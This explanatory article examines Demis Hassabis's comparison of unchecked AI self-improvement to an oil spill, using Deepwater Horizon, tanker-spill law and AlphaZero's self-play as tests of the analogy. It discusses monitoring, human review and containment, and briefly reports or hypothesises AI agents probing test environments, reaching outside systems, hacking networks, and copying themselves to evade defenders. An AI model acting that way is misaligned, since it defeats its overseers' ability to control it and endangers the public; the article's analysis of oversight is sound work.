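# Demis Hassabis's comparison of unchecked AI progress to an oil spill

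## What Hassabis said in the Masters of Scale interview

In November 2026, on the business podcast Masters of Scale, Demis Hassabis compared unchecked progress in AI to an oil spill. He urged AI companies to spend more on watching what their systems do, and to keep people in a position to approve or stop the next step. Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, which builds the Gemini AI models. He won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures.

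If an AI accident would behave like oil in the sea, money spent on prevention is worth far more than money spent on clean-up, and a company that waits for clear evidence of harm has waited too long. Acting early is much less urgent if such accidents are closer to ordinary software faults, which engineers find and patch every day.

### The record of the interview

Masters of Scale has several hosts, and its website lists Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the investment firm Greylock, as the founding host. Hoffman spoke with Hassabis, according to a Chinese-language summary on the web portal Sina (新浪网), *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026). The summary, dated 15 November 2026, calls the conversation recent but gives no date for the episode, so the interview took place by then.

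This account of the interview relies on two summaries, not a transcript, and they overlap only partly. The oil spill comparison comes from the English-language summary, which puts only the words "oil spill" in quotation marks. Its explanation that such an event is hard to contain once it happens may be Hassabis's own or the summariser's. Only this summary includes the call for companies to spend more on monitoring. The Chinese summary doesn't mention an oil spill, but it gives a fuller account of the fear behind the comparison and a longer list of safety measures.

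The omission is only weak evidence against the comparison. The Chinese summary covers the conversation under six short headings, including drug discovery, machine consciousness and how a business should choose between models, so it could easily have left out a vivid phrase. Its author also admires Hassabis, telling readers that his predictions come true every time, and is unlikely to have included awkward qualifications. Only two words are available as evidence of exactly what Hassabis was claiming about spills.

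Hassabis's job title also needs correcting. He stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August, but the Chinese news site Phoenix still gave him that title on 1 December 2026, in *AI或逼近自我进化临界点，英国首相划出红线，谷歌DeepMind CEO表态支持* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, a computer scientist who joined DeepMind in 2012, succeeded him as head of the laboratory, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Hassabis became chair, and also chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) had the new title right by October. As chair, Hassabis can press for more monitoring, but Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory that would have to supply the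 staff and computing time.

### Models, agents and loops

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time; Google's Gemini 4 models are examples. When such a model is used as a chatbot, it answers questions and a person decides what to do with the answers. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In a May 2026 talk at Stanford University, covered in The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026), Hassabis gave the example of an agent that books a week's holiday across 20 websites. A system can split a goal into tasks, choose actions and adapt to feedback without consciousness or human-like intent, as the Mail & Guardian opinion piece *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) stresses. Agents differ from chatbots in safety because a chatbot's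 wrong answer has to be acted on by somebody before it takes effect, while an agent's wrong action has usually taken effect by the time anyone reads about it.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. Each round involves thinking of a change to the model, writing the code, running the training, measuring whether the new model is better, and deciding whether to build on it. AI can do some of these steps while people do the rest. The loop is closed when no human reviews or approves any step.

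People on both sides of the argument about RSI often conflate these two situations. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who works at OpenAI, distinguishes them in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. He points out that using AI to improve AI is a longstanding practice in the field, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat it as a disease. But he calls it a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and he supports laws against this worldwide. He and Hassabis agree about this closed loop. Ball writes in a personal capacity, though his employer has an interest in the matter.

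The open version is well under way. Ball cites a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It found that by October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. There is dispute over how much of that speedup is due to AI. Critics Ball mentions point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster, and that the company redacted much of the underlying data in the public report.

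According to the Chinese summary, Hassabis explained in the interview that mathematics, computer code and games suit this kind of loop because they have fairly clear ways to check a result. A system can therefore improve through self-play (training against copies of itself), artificial training data and feedback. A computer can confirm that a game was won or that a program passed its tests without a person watching, so the people who used to do the checking are the easiest part of the process to remove. Hassabis's laboratory built AlphaZero, which learned to play games through self-play. He had also described how AI handled chess in an earlier video about his fear of AI going rogue, which ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presented in August.

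The two remedies do different jobs. Monitoring means watching what an AI system does, and where possible its written reasoning, to catch harmful behaviour. A human in the loop is a person who must approve a step before it takes effect, or who can stop it. A company can have monitoring without a human in the loop if, for example, it logs every action an agent takes but nobody reads the log until days later. Human approval can also be a formality. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers may turn into "rubber stamps" when they cannot check in time what AI agents have done. The worry has some substance at a company like Anthropic, which puts Claude's share of its codebase at around 80%. Cao prefers to measure oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and grasp how serious it is.

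### Three claims

The comparison and the advice contain three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others were false.

- A failure of advanced AI would be far harder to undo than to prevent.
- The likeliest route to such a failure is self-improvement without human review.
- Monitoring and human review are the remedy.

The most natural reading of "oil spill" is that the harm is hard to undo, but this claim has the least support in the record. Some AI failures are hard to undo. If a thief copies a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the model, the company cannot get the copies back, and Cybernews describes researchers' fear that a leak would let anyone run a powerful closed model independently. Much the same is true when a company publishes the weights on purpose. Hassabis said in the interview that such open models make it easier for a business to handle sensitive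 data and customise the system, but also bring problems of misuse and of responsibility for how people deploy them. Other failures are easy to reverse. A company that finds its new chatbot giving bad advice can put the old one back the same afternoon. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on which failures it covers, and that can't be determined from the two quoted words.

The Chinese summary is more helpful on the route to failure. According to it, Hassabis worried that closed-loop RSI, with human review taken out, might push the speed of development beyond control and produce an intelligence that people find hard to understand. These problems are separate, because reviewers may still be studying one version when its successor is already at work, even if every model is intelligible, and a system that nobody understands is a problem even if it arrives slowly. Neither problem shows that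 the closed loop is the most likely route to failure, and the summary doesn't attribute that claim to him. At Stanford he also gave weight to a different danger, people who use AI to design pathogens or launch cyberattacks. They don't need self-improving AI, and having an engineer approve each step of a model's development does not directly stop them.

The remedy has the strongest sourcing of the three. Both summaries include a version of it, and Hassabis publicly repeated half of it soon afterwards. At the end of November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, issued a statement warning that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human instruction. He said people must be able to recognise when AI goes wrong and step in. Hassabis reposted the statement and, according to 凤凰网, added that both human oversight and safety standards that change with the technology are essential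 to managing the risks.

Monitoring is somewhat at odds with the oil spill comparison, because it detects trouble that has already begun. The more an AI failure resembles a spill, the less it helps to detect it after it starts, and the more safety depends on measures that act beforehand, such as a person who must approve the step or a barrier the system cannot cross. Monitoring helps with a spill-like failure only if it picks up early signs, like an agent probing the edges of its test environment (the closed-off computer system in which developers try out a model before release), and if somebody can act on the alarm before the damage spreads. How often that happens is an empirical question that the comparison cannot settle.

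### The other measures

According to the Chinese summary, Hassabis also called for stronger cyber defence and the isolation of agents, in addition to monitoring and review. Both are forms of containment, which means keeping a system or its effects within set limits, or bringing them back within limits after a failure. Cyber defence protects the model from intruders, while isolation separates the agent from other systems. These measures fit the oil spill comparison better than monitoring does, because they work even if nobody has noticed a problem.

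Hassabis made two further proposals that involve people from outside the company. The first is a profession of specialist third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. At Stanford he had also asked for regular independent evaluations of what models can do. The second is for laboratories to share what they learn about safety and to red-team one another, which means deliberately attacking each other's systems to find weaknesses before somebody else does. Rival laboratories have the skill to do this and good reason to be thorough, but a thorough attack on an unreleased model requires access that its developer will be slow to give a competitor, because it has commercial secrets to protect.

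His last recommendation was that, for now, developers should give priority to intelligent tools that people can correct and stop. He based this partly on a distinction between intelligence and consciousness. In his view, a system that claims to have feelings or behaves like a person has not thereby shown that it experiences anything. Whether anyone should build a conscious entity is a question about moral status, which he would leave to several disciplines and society at large. Building tools first has a practical advantage, because switching off a tool wrongs nobody and people can therefore do it without moral objection while that discussion continues.

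### What he had said before

Hassabis had expressed similar concerns before the interview, on 22 May 2026, in a conversation with Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, at the university's business school. Those remarks are better documented, because the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published a transcript in June. The Stanford Daily reported that he called the arrival of advanced AI a "species-level transition" that leaves humanity "little margin for error" over the next decade. He said the technology was advancing about ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution. He also said the public was "right to be concerned" and disagreed with people in the industry who think the risks are overblown. At Stanford, his comparisons were to nuclear weapons and climate change.

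The idea of having little margin for error is close to the thought behind the oil spill comparison. So is climate change, where, as with an oil spill, the damage outlasts the decision that caused it. But no single company or country can solve the problems of nuclear weapons and climate change by behaving well. Hassabis drew that conclusion at Stanford, where he argued for more international coordination on regulation within five to ten years. The summaries of the podcast instead emphasize what companies should do.

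In an interview at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Hassabis argued that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, and that rules work only if most nations agree to them (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). In another interview, published four days after the Stanford talk, he said of self-improving systems that "all the leading labs are quite focused on that", and expected clear gains in the speed of research (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He added that he was discussing possible safety measures with the heads of other laboratories, but would not give specifics.

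These remarks expose a weak point in the podcast advice. Human review takes time, which a laboratory in a race has little of. A company that slows its own loop so that people can read what the AI has done bears the whole delay itself, while its rivals share in the added safety and may overtake it. Hassabis seems to have seen this well before November. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported his July proposal for a watchdog led by the United States. That plan would not leave the matter to each company's conscience.

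## Deepwater Horizon: what containing a real oil spill involved

Hassabis does not name a particular spill in either summary of the interview. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon accident in the Gulf of Mexico is a good test of his comparison because investigators and a federal court reconstructed it almost hour by hour, and engineers spent months trying to stop the leak. The oil company BP was drilling an exploratory well, Macondo, about 50 miles off Louisiana in roughly 5,000 feet of water. It had hired the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and its crew from the drilling company Transocean. A third company, Halliburton, pumped the cement meant to seal the well.

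### Warnings before the blowout

Drillers use the weight of a fluid called mud to hold down oil and gas. On 20 April 2010 the crew was about to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is far lighter, so that the rig could move on and a cheaper one could finish the job. The cement at the bottom of the well would then have to hold back the oil and gas.

Three of Halliburton's four laboratory tests indicated that the cement mix was unstable, according to *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the final report by the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. Halliburton sent BP one of these results without comment, and the Commission found no evidence that anyone at BP had examined it. The fourth test was more favourable, but Halliburton may not have had the result when it pumped the cement. BP had specialists on the rig to check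 the finished seal, but sent them home on the morning of the accident because no fluid had leaked into the rock during pumping, which its engineers took as a sign of success.

The last test of the seal was to bring the pressure in the well down to zero and see whether it stayed there, as it should if nothing is leaking in. The crew bled off the pressure in the drill pipe three times, and each time it rose again, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi). According to the BP men present, a Transocean supervisor attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid pressed on a rubber seal that passed the pressure on. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow for half an hour, and at 8 p.m. declared the well sound. The pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi, and the Commission concluded that only a leak could have caused that.

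From 9:01 p.m. the pressure in the drill pipe rose although the pumps were running at a constant rate. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps for six minutes to check the returning fluid for traces of oil, and the pressure rose by about 250 psi when it should have held steady or fallen. Apparently nobody noticed the increase. Soon after 9:40 mud was spewing onto the rig floor. The first explosion came at 9:49, and eleven people died.

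The rig had both of Hassabis's remedies in some form. Sensors sent readings to screens on board and to BP's staff on shore, and people had to judge the pressure test before work continued. The instruments detected the problem, and the people on duty could have stopped. They had a clear standard for failure but set it aside once a colleague offered an explanation for the reading. The Commission was judging with hindsight, and some of the data sank with the rig, so nobody knows exactly what the crew's screens showed. Still, its view that better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout is hard to dispute, given how many chances there were to catch the problem. An AI company that relies on human reviewers has to decide beforehand which findings will halt work, or its reviewers can explain away a bad result as the crew did.

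### Why the blowout preventer failed

The last safeguard was the blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves on the sea floor. Its most important part was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that could cut through the drill pipe and close the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) concludes that these blades closed on the first night, days earlier than previous investigations had found. By then the crew had closed other valves in the stack to control the well, and the drill pipe had buckled because of the difference in pressure between its inside and outside. The blades punctured the off-centre pipe without sealing it, and far more oil and gas rushed out.

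Nobody saw the pipe bend, so this account rests on pressure records and calculation, though the Board had a full set of test data that earlier investigators lacked. The Board also found that the ram had nearly failed to fire. The ram had two control systems in case one failed. One had a wiring fault that had drained a battery and disabled the system. The other had a different wiring fault and battery failure, and probably worked only because these two faults happened to cancel each other out. BP and Transocean regularly tested the parts they needed for everyday drilling, but not the emergency systems. An AI developer that has never tried to shut down a running model under realistic conditions is likewise relying on an untested emergency system.

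### Eighty-seven days of attempts

The rig sank on 22 April. The next day Mary Landry, the Coast Guard admiral in charge of the federal response, said the blowout preventer appeared to have worked. By mid-afternoon underwater robots had found oil leaking from the riser, the long pipe that had connected the well to the rig. Engineers spent about two weeks trying to close the preventer's valves with the robots. The National Commission's preliminary staff paper, *Stopping the Spill*, reports that nobody realised for nearly ten days that one control panel operated the wrong ram. Transocean had changed the plumbing without properly recording it.

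The one accepted remedy was a relief well, a second hole that meets the original well deep underground so that engineers can plug the original. BP began drilling one on 2 May and expected it to take about 100 days. Any faster remedy required BP to adapt shallow-water equipment or invent something new.

BP first tried a 98-ton steel dome, which it lowered towards the largest leak in early May. Gas mixed with seawater to form icy crystals, which blocked the opening and made the dome so buoyant that it began floating up towards the ships. BP had planned for crystals to form after installation, but not on the way down. In mid-May it pushed a narrow tube into the broken riser. The tube worked, but it collected only about 22,000 barrels in nine days, less than half a day's flow by later estimates.

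From 26 to 28 May BP attempted a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the top of the well at up to 80 barrels a minute to force the oil back down. At times it added golf balls and pieces of tyre to clog the oil's path. BP's vice president of engineering later told the Commission's staff that the planned pumping was unlikely to work against a flow of more than 15,000 barrels a day. The government's official estimate at the time was 5,000 barrels a day, but it later estimated that month's flow at about 60,000.

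BP added to the confusion by repeatedly telling officials that its best estimate was 5,000 barrels a day while its own documents had much higher figures, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015). BP also pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress. The court found no proof that the lie delayed the capping, because government scientists had never trusted the number, but the Commission's staff thought the lack of an accurate estimate may have hindered BP's planning. Both can be right, since officials could distrust BP's figure and still not know the actual flow rate.

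The top kill's failure also made BP and the government afraid to close the well. One explanation for the failure was that pressure-relief disks in the well's steel lining had collapsed. If so, sealing the top might force oil out through the sides and up through the seabed, where it would be nearly impossible to contain. They turned to collecting the oil instead. By 8 June a loose-fitting cap was catching nearly 15,000 barrels a day, and from 16 June a second vessel burned as many as 10,000 more each day.

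A capping stack, a smaller blowout preventer that fits tightly over the old one, stopped the flow. BP's engineers had discussed the idea within a week of the accident, and they installed the stack by 12 July. Before BP closed it, a government team estimated that about 100,000 barrels would have to escape sideways before oil broke through the seabed. The team concluded that the oil's path would close again if BP reopened the valves quickly enough, and chose sonar, seismic and pressure readings to give warning in time. BP shut the well on 15 July, the 87th day counting the day of the blowout. The relief well reached Macondo on 16 September, and the government declared the well dead three days later.

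Monitoring was much better in July than in April, mainly because the team designed it around a response they could carry out. They knew what a leak would look like, how long they had to act, and which valves to reopen.

Outsiders also helped, but they took weeks to become useful. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had at most five people in Houston overseeing BP's work. When senior officials asked two of its employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company. Scientists from the national laboratories had to learn deepwater engineering on the job. BP's competitors had the expertise, and in July Exxon and Shell pointed out risks that led officials to delay closing the well by a day. But BP thought its rivals had a conflict of interest. One industry participant said that he rarely saw non-public data and that company staff worried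 about legal consequences. AI laboratories would probably meet the same obstacles if they red-teamed one another, as Hassabis suggested.

Much of the improvisation was avoidable. BP had an approved response plan of more than 500 pages, but its plan for stopping a deepwater blowout at the source was essentially to try the blowout preventer, drill a relief well and assemble experts. The other parties in the case argued that BP could have closed the well within 24 days if it had had a capping stack ready. The court did not adopt that figure, but it agreed that the technology existed and that building or planning for a stack beforehand would have saved time. No regulation specifically required a stack, and keeping one was not industry practice. BP spent over $1.6 billion on controlling the source. The case for spending early therefore applies to containment equipment as well as to prevention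 and monitoring.

### How much oil, and where it went

The government estimated the total at about 4.9 million barrels. MIT Sloan (2024) notes that at the estimated rate of 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day, the well released as much oil every four to five days as the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill, previously the largest in US waters.

The court's figure was lower. The government argued that 5.0 million barrels had left the reservoir, and BP argued for 3.26 million. The judge settled on 4.0 million, then subtracted 810,000 barrels of oil that BP had collected before it reached the sea, leaving 3.19 million in the Gulf. The two sides disagreed partly because the government thought the flow started high and fell as the reservoir lost pressure, while BP thought it grew as obstructions in the well wore away. The judge pointed out that the well had no meter, and he gave no calculation of his own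 for the 4.0 million.

Lehr, Bristol and Possolo (2010), in *Oil Budget Calculator*, led the federal estimate of what became of the oil. The Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* gives the final shares:

| Fate of the oil | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Recovered directly from the well | 17% |
| Burned at sea | 5% |
| Skimmed | 3% |
| Dispersed with chemicals | 16% |
| Dispersed naturally | 13% |
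| Evaporated or dissolved | 24% |
| Remainder | 22% |

People removed only a quarter of the oil, mostly straight from the well. Burning and skimming oil already in the sea removed just 8% of the total. Chemical dispersants break oil into small droplets but leave it in the water. In *Breaking down the science in the government's "oil budget" report on the Gulf*, a critique of an earlier version of these figures, the environmental campaign group NRDC put the error on recovered, burned and skimmed oil at about 10%, but thought the figure for dispersed oil could be wrong by a factor of two or more. It also stressed that an oil budget does not measure environmental harm. Even with those doubts, the numbers strongly support the idea that a spill is much easier to prevent than to clean up.

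### The law after Exxon Valdez

The Exxon Valdez spill in Alaskan waters had already led Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed in August 1990. The Act required new oil tankers of more than 5,000 gross tons to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ones, according to *Senate Report 104-292*. The inner hull can keep the oil in when an accident tears the outer one. The Act also set up a federal system of liability for spills. EPA's *Summary of the Oil Pollution Act* says the Act also requires vessels and storage facilities to submit plans for responding to large discharges, and provides for a clean-up fund. A tax on oil finances the fund, which pays when the responsible company cannot or will not.

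Tanker spills have since become much rarer. The main source is ITOPF (2026), a non-profit that represents most of the world's tanker owners and has kept records since 1970. In the 1990s, 358 spills of at least 7 tonnes lost 1,134,000 tonnes of oil, according to IIMS's *ITOPF oil tanker spill statistics 2024 report*. In the 2000s there were 181 spills and 196,000 tonnes lost, and in the 2010s there were 63 spills and 164,000 tonnes lost. The decline in the number of spills has now stalled. This decade has averaged about seven spills of this size a year, slightly above the 6.3 of the 2010s. In 2025 there were six, which lost about 4,000 tonnes.

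The Act very likely contributed to the fall, but these figures can't show how much, because other things in shipping changed too. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills in U.S. Coastal Waters* concludes that the Exxon Valdez spill played a large role in prompting actions that contributed to the decline in US waters, especially in the volume spilled. US oil imports and consumption were rising at the time, so a shrinking oil trade cannot explain that decline. But ITOPF counts spills worldwide, and the fall began before the Act. Maritime Cyprus' *ITOPF worldwide oil tanker spill statistics 2025* (2026) puts the drop since the 1970s at over 90%, which implies more than 70 spills a year in that decade. The average was already down to about 36 in the 1990s, when single-hulled tankers were still in service. Volumes are a poor guide over short periods because a few disasters dominate them.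 A single incident caused about 70% of the oil lost in the 2010s.

The tanker record also leaves out Deepwater Horizon because, as Our World in Data's *Track oil spills from tankers since the 1970s* notes, ITOPF does not count offshore platforms. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* treats 5,000 barrels as about 700 tonnes. At that rate, even the court's lower figure comes to roughly 450,000 tonnes, more than the total from all tanker spills of 7 tonnes or more between 2000 and 2025. Congress had responded to the kind of accident it had just seen by requiring double hulls, which do nothing to prevent a spill from a well. AI incident-reporting laws may help regulators notice new kinds of accident sooner, but only after an accident has happened.

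### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison's main point is sound for oil. Because AI differs from oil, some of its failures are worse than a spill and others are much easier to handle.

An AI agent, unlike oil, could copy itself, look for a way round a barrier or hide from the people trying to find it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At Macondo, companies held back information. BP understated the flow, and the Commission believed Halliburton never told BP about two of its failed cement tests. AI companies may have similar reasons to play down a problem.

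Oil also weathers. An estimated 37% of the Deepwater Horizon oil evaporated, dissolved or dispersed naturally, although dissolved or dispersed oil can still do harm. A stolen copy of an AI model doesn't decay, though it may become less dangerous as people build better defences.

On the other hand, a company whose model is misbehaving on its own computers can cut the power, provided that it notices and the shutdown works. BP knew exactly where its leak was and still needed 87 days to close it, because the well was a mile underwater and nobody had the right equipment. If copies of the model are running on other people's machines, the problem is closer to what the engineers feared in June 2010, which was that oil might start coming up through the seabed and leave them with no single opening to cap.

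As an illustration, suppose a well leaks an average of 56,000 barrels a day. It releases 1.12 million barrels in 20 days and 560,000 in 10, so if damage is proportional to volume, stopping the leak in half the time halves the damage. Now suppose a program starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles every two days. There are 1,024 copies after 20 days but only 32 after 10, so stopping it in half the time prevents about 97% of the copies.

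Early detection therefore matters far more when the threat copies itself, which is the best argument for Hassabis's emphasis on monitoring. Incomplete containment also helps less. A device that catches 90% of a leak prevents 90% of the further pollution for as long as it stays in place, but if defenders delete 1,023 of the 1,024 copies and the last one keeps doubling at the same rate, there are 1,024 again 20 days later.

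The doubling time is an assumption, and no real program could keep doubling for long, because it would run out of machines it could use and people would start to block it. The number of copies also doesn't determine the damage, since a thousand idle copies may do less harm than one with access to a bank. If one operator controls all the machines, the number of copies hardly affects how difficult they are to stop, because one command can stop 1,024 of them as easily as 32.

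## AlphaZero, the self-taught system Hassabis used as his example

Unlike the hypothetical self-copying program in that illustration, AlphaZero is a real system. It improved very quickly with nobody reviewing its work, and it did no harm. DeepMind introduced it in late 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It began with the rules and random moves, and within hours it played better chess than Stockfish, a champion chess program. In December 2018 the journal Science published the full account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. Hassabis was the last-named author.

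### What Hassabis said about it

ChessBase quoted Hassabis's description of AlphaZero in August 2026, but he probably gave it that spring. The quotation almost exactly matches a passage in his interview with the journalist Cleo Abram, *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*. That interview was out by 29 April, the date of Infobae's *Cómo la IA AlphaFold, impulsada por el CEO de Google DeepMind, resolvió* (2026).

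Hassabis told Abram that AlphaZero starts by playing 100,000 more or less random games against itself. Those games train a second version, which plays slightly better, and its games train a third. After 16 or 17 versions, the program plays better than the world champion. Hassabis once watched this happen in chess over a single day. At lunchtime he could just about compete with it, by teatime it was better than any grandmaster, and by dinner it was better than the world champion.

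He brought up AI "going rogue or going off the rails" later in the interview, after a question about how governments should use AI, and didn't mention AlphaZero there. He was concerned about AI agents, whose developers would have to specify their goals clearly and build guardrails that the agents could not get round or accidentally breach. He called this an incredibly hard technical challenge and thought it might become a problem in two to four years. By October, after AI agents had hacked into corporate networks, he was calling such incidents "early warning shots", according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026).

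Hassabis's warning concerns systems that improve themselves without strong human oversight. AlphaZero is an early and unusually safe example of self-improvement, so a headline saying that it "could escape control" gets his warning wrong.

### How the program learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search algorithm. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and 1 is a win. Before training, the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) are random, so both outputs are useless.

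The search improves on the network's suggestions by looking ahead. It builds a tree of positions, with the current one at the root and a branch for each move. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move. Each simulation follows a series of moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update the average value of every move along the path.

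Silver and colleagues explain in words how a simulation chooses its moves: it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good positions. Straka (2020), in *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, a university lecture, gives the formula:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

$$C(s) = \log\frac{1+N(s)+c_{\text{base}}}{c_{\text{base}}} + c_{\text{init}}$$

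Here $s$ is a position, $a$ is a legal move, and $\arg\max$ means the simulation takes the move $a^*$ with the highest total. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, from the point of view of the player making it. $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move. $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited the position, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it then tried move $a$. The second term shrinks as a move's count rises, which pushes the search towards moves it has tried less often. $C(s)$ sets the strength of that push. With DeepMind's constants, $c_{\text{init}} = 1.25$ and $c_{\text{base}} = 19652$, $C(s)$ rises only to about 1.29 after 800 visits. Straka points out that DeepMind published no experiments to support these constants and never explained why it had modified the standard formula.

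Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has run 100 simulations from it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.30 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | −0.20 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

The next simulation tries B, although the network gave A twice the probability. If the simulation reaches a new position worth 0.51 to the player choosing B, then B has 21 visits and an average value of (20 × 0.30 + 0.51) / 21 = 0.31. Suppose that after 800 simulations A has 240 visits, B has 520 and C has 40. Dividing each count by 800 gives the search's probabilities of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05.

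AlphaZero then picks a move. For the first 15 moves of a game, it picks at random in proportion to the visits, which adds variety to its training. After that it plays the most visited move. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) notes that the 15-move limit appears in the Science paper. AlphaZero also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root, a step the example leaves out. The same network plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the result.

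Training then adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the actual result $z$ with the network's estimate $v$. In the second term, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ lists the search's probabilities and $\mathbf{p}$ lists the network's. $\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$ multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move and adds up the products. In the third term, $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly training discourages large parameters.

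If the player in the example goes on to win, $z$ is 1. If the network estimated 0.10, the first term is 0.81. The second term is 1.05, and would fall to 0.79 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. Each training step uses 4,096 positions to adjust the parameters slightly, so that in similar positions the network tends to give B a higher probability and predict a better result. The next search starts from these better estimates and produces a better target for the network.

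Without $z$, the result of the game, the search and the network could reinforce each other's errors, because the search's probabilities rest mostly on the network's own estimates. The result comes from the rules of the game, which neither the search nor the network can change.

Hassabis's 17 versions are a simplification, and closer to an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero. That program tested each new version against the best one so far and switched to it only if it won by a margin of 55%. DeepMind removed this test for AlphaZero, which updates a single network continually and always plays with the latest parameters. Separate training runs still reached similar strength. AlphaZero also played far more than 17 rounds of 100,000 games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper,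 puts the number of chess games at 44 million.

### The matches against Stockfish

The chess training took about nine hours and 700,000 steps. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) to play the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. (The 2017 version of the paper gives 64 for training.) Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on one chip, so the amount of hardware contributed a lot to the speed of learning. AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish after four hours, or 300,000 steps, in test games with one second per move.

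DeepMind announced AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish in December 2017. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72. ChessBase's *alpha zero comparing orang utans and apples* (2017) collected reactions from chess professionals and fans. ChessBase later recalled critics' complaints that AlphaZero had run on a "supercomputer" and that Stockfish had been "nothing short of crippled".

The critics' complaint about a supercomputer applies to AlphaZero's training but not to the match, which it played on one machine with four TPUs. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. The critics had a stronger objection to Stockfish's settings. Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Both programs also had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves for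 hard ones.

For the 2018 paper, DeepMind ran a new match of 1,000 games. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship it had won in 2016, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the other 839, Pete reported in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* for Chess.com. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 57%, compared with 64% in the first match. The smaller margin suggests that the critics were partly right about the conditions, though slower games may simply produce more draws.

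AlphaZero also won by large margins against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves. It beat Stockfish even when it had only a tenth as much thinking time. These results answer the main objections, but DeepMind ran all the matches itself, and the two programs used chips too different to compare exactly. A member of the team said in a forum discussion, *Alphazero news*, that DeepMind had published detailed pseudocode, an outline of the program, so that others could replicate the work.

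The same method beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, in 91% of games and AlphaGo Zero in 61% of Go games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

### Why it stayed contained

Nobody approved the moves in those 44 million games or the changes to the network, so the training was a closed loop while it ran. People chose the settings, decided how long it would run and tested the result. AlphaZero was safe because its abilities were limited, which makes it a counterexample to the idea that a closed loop is dangerous in itself.

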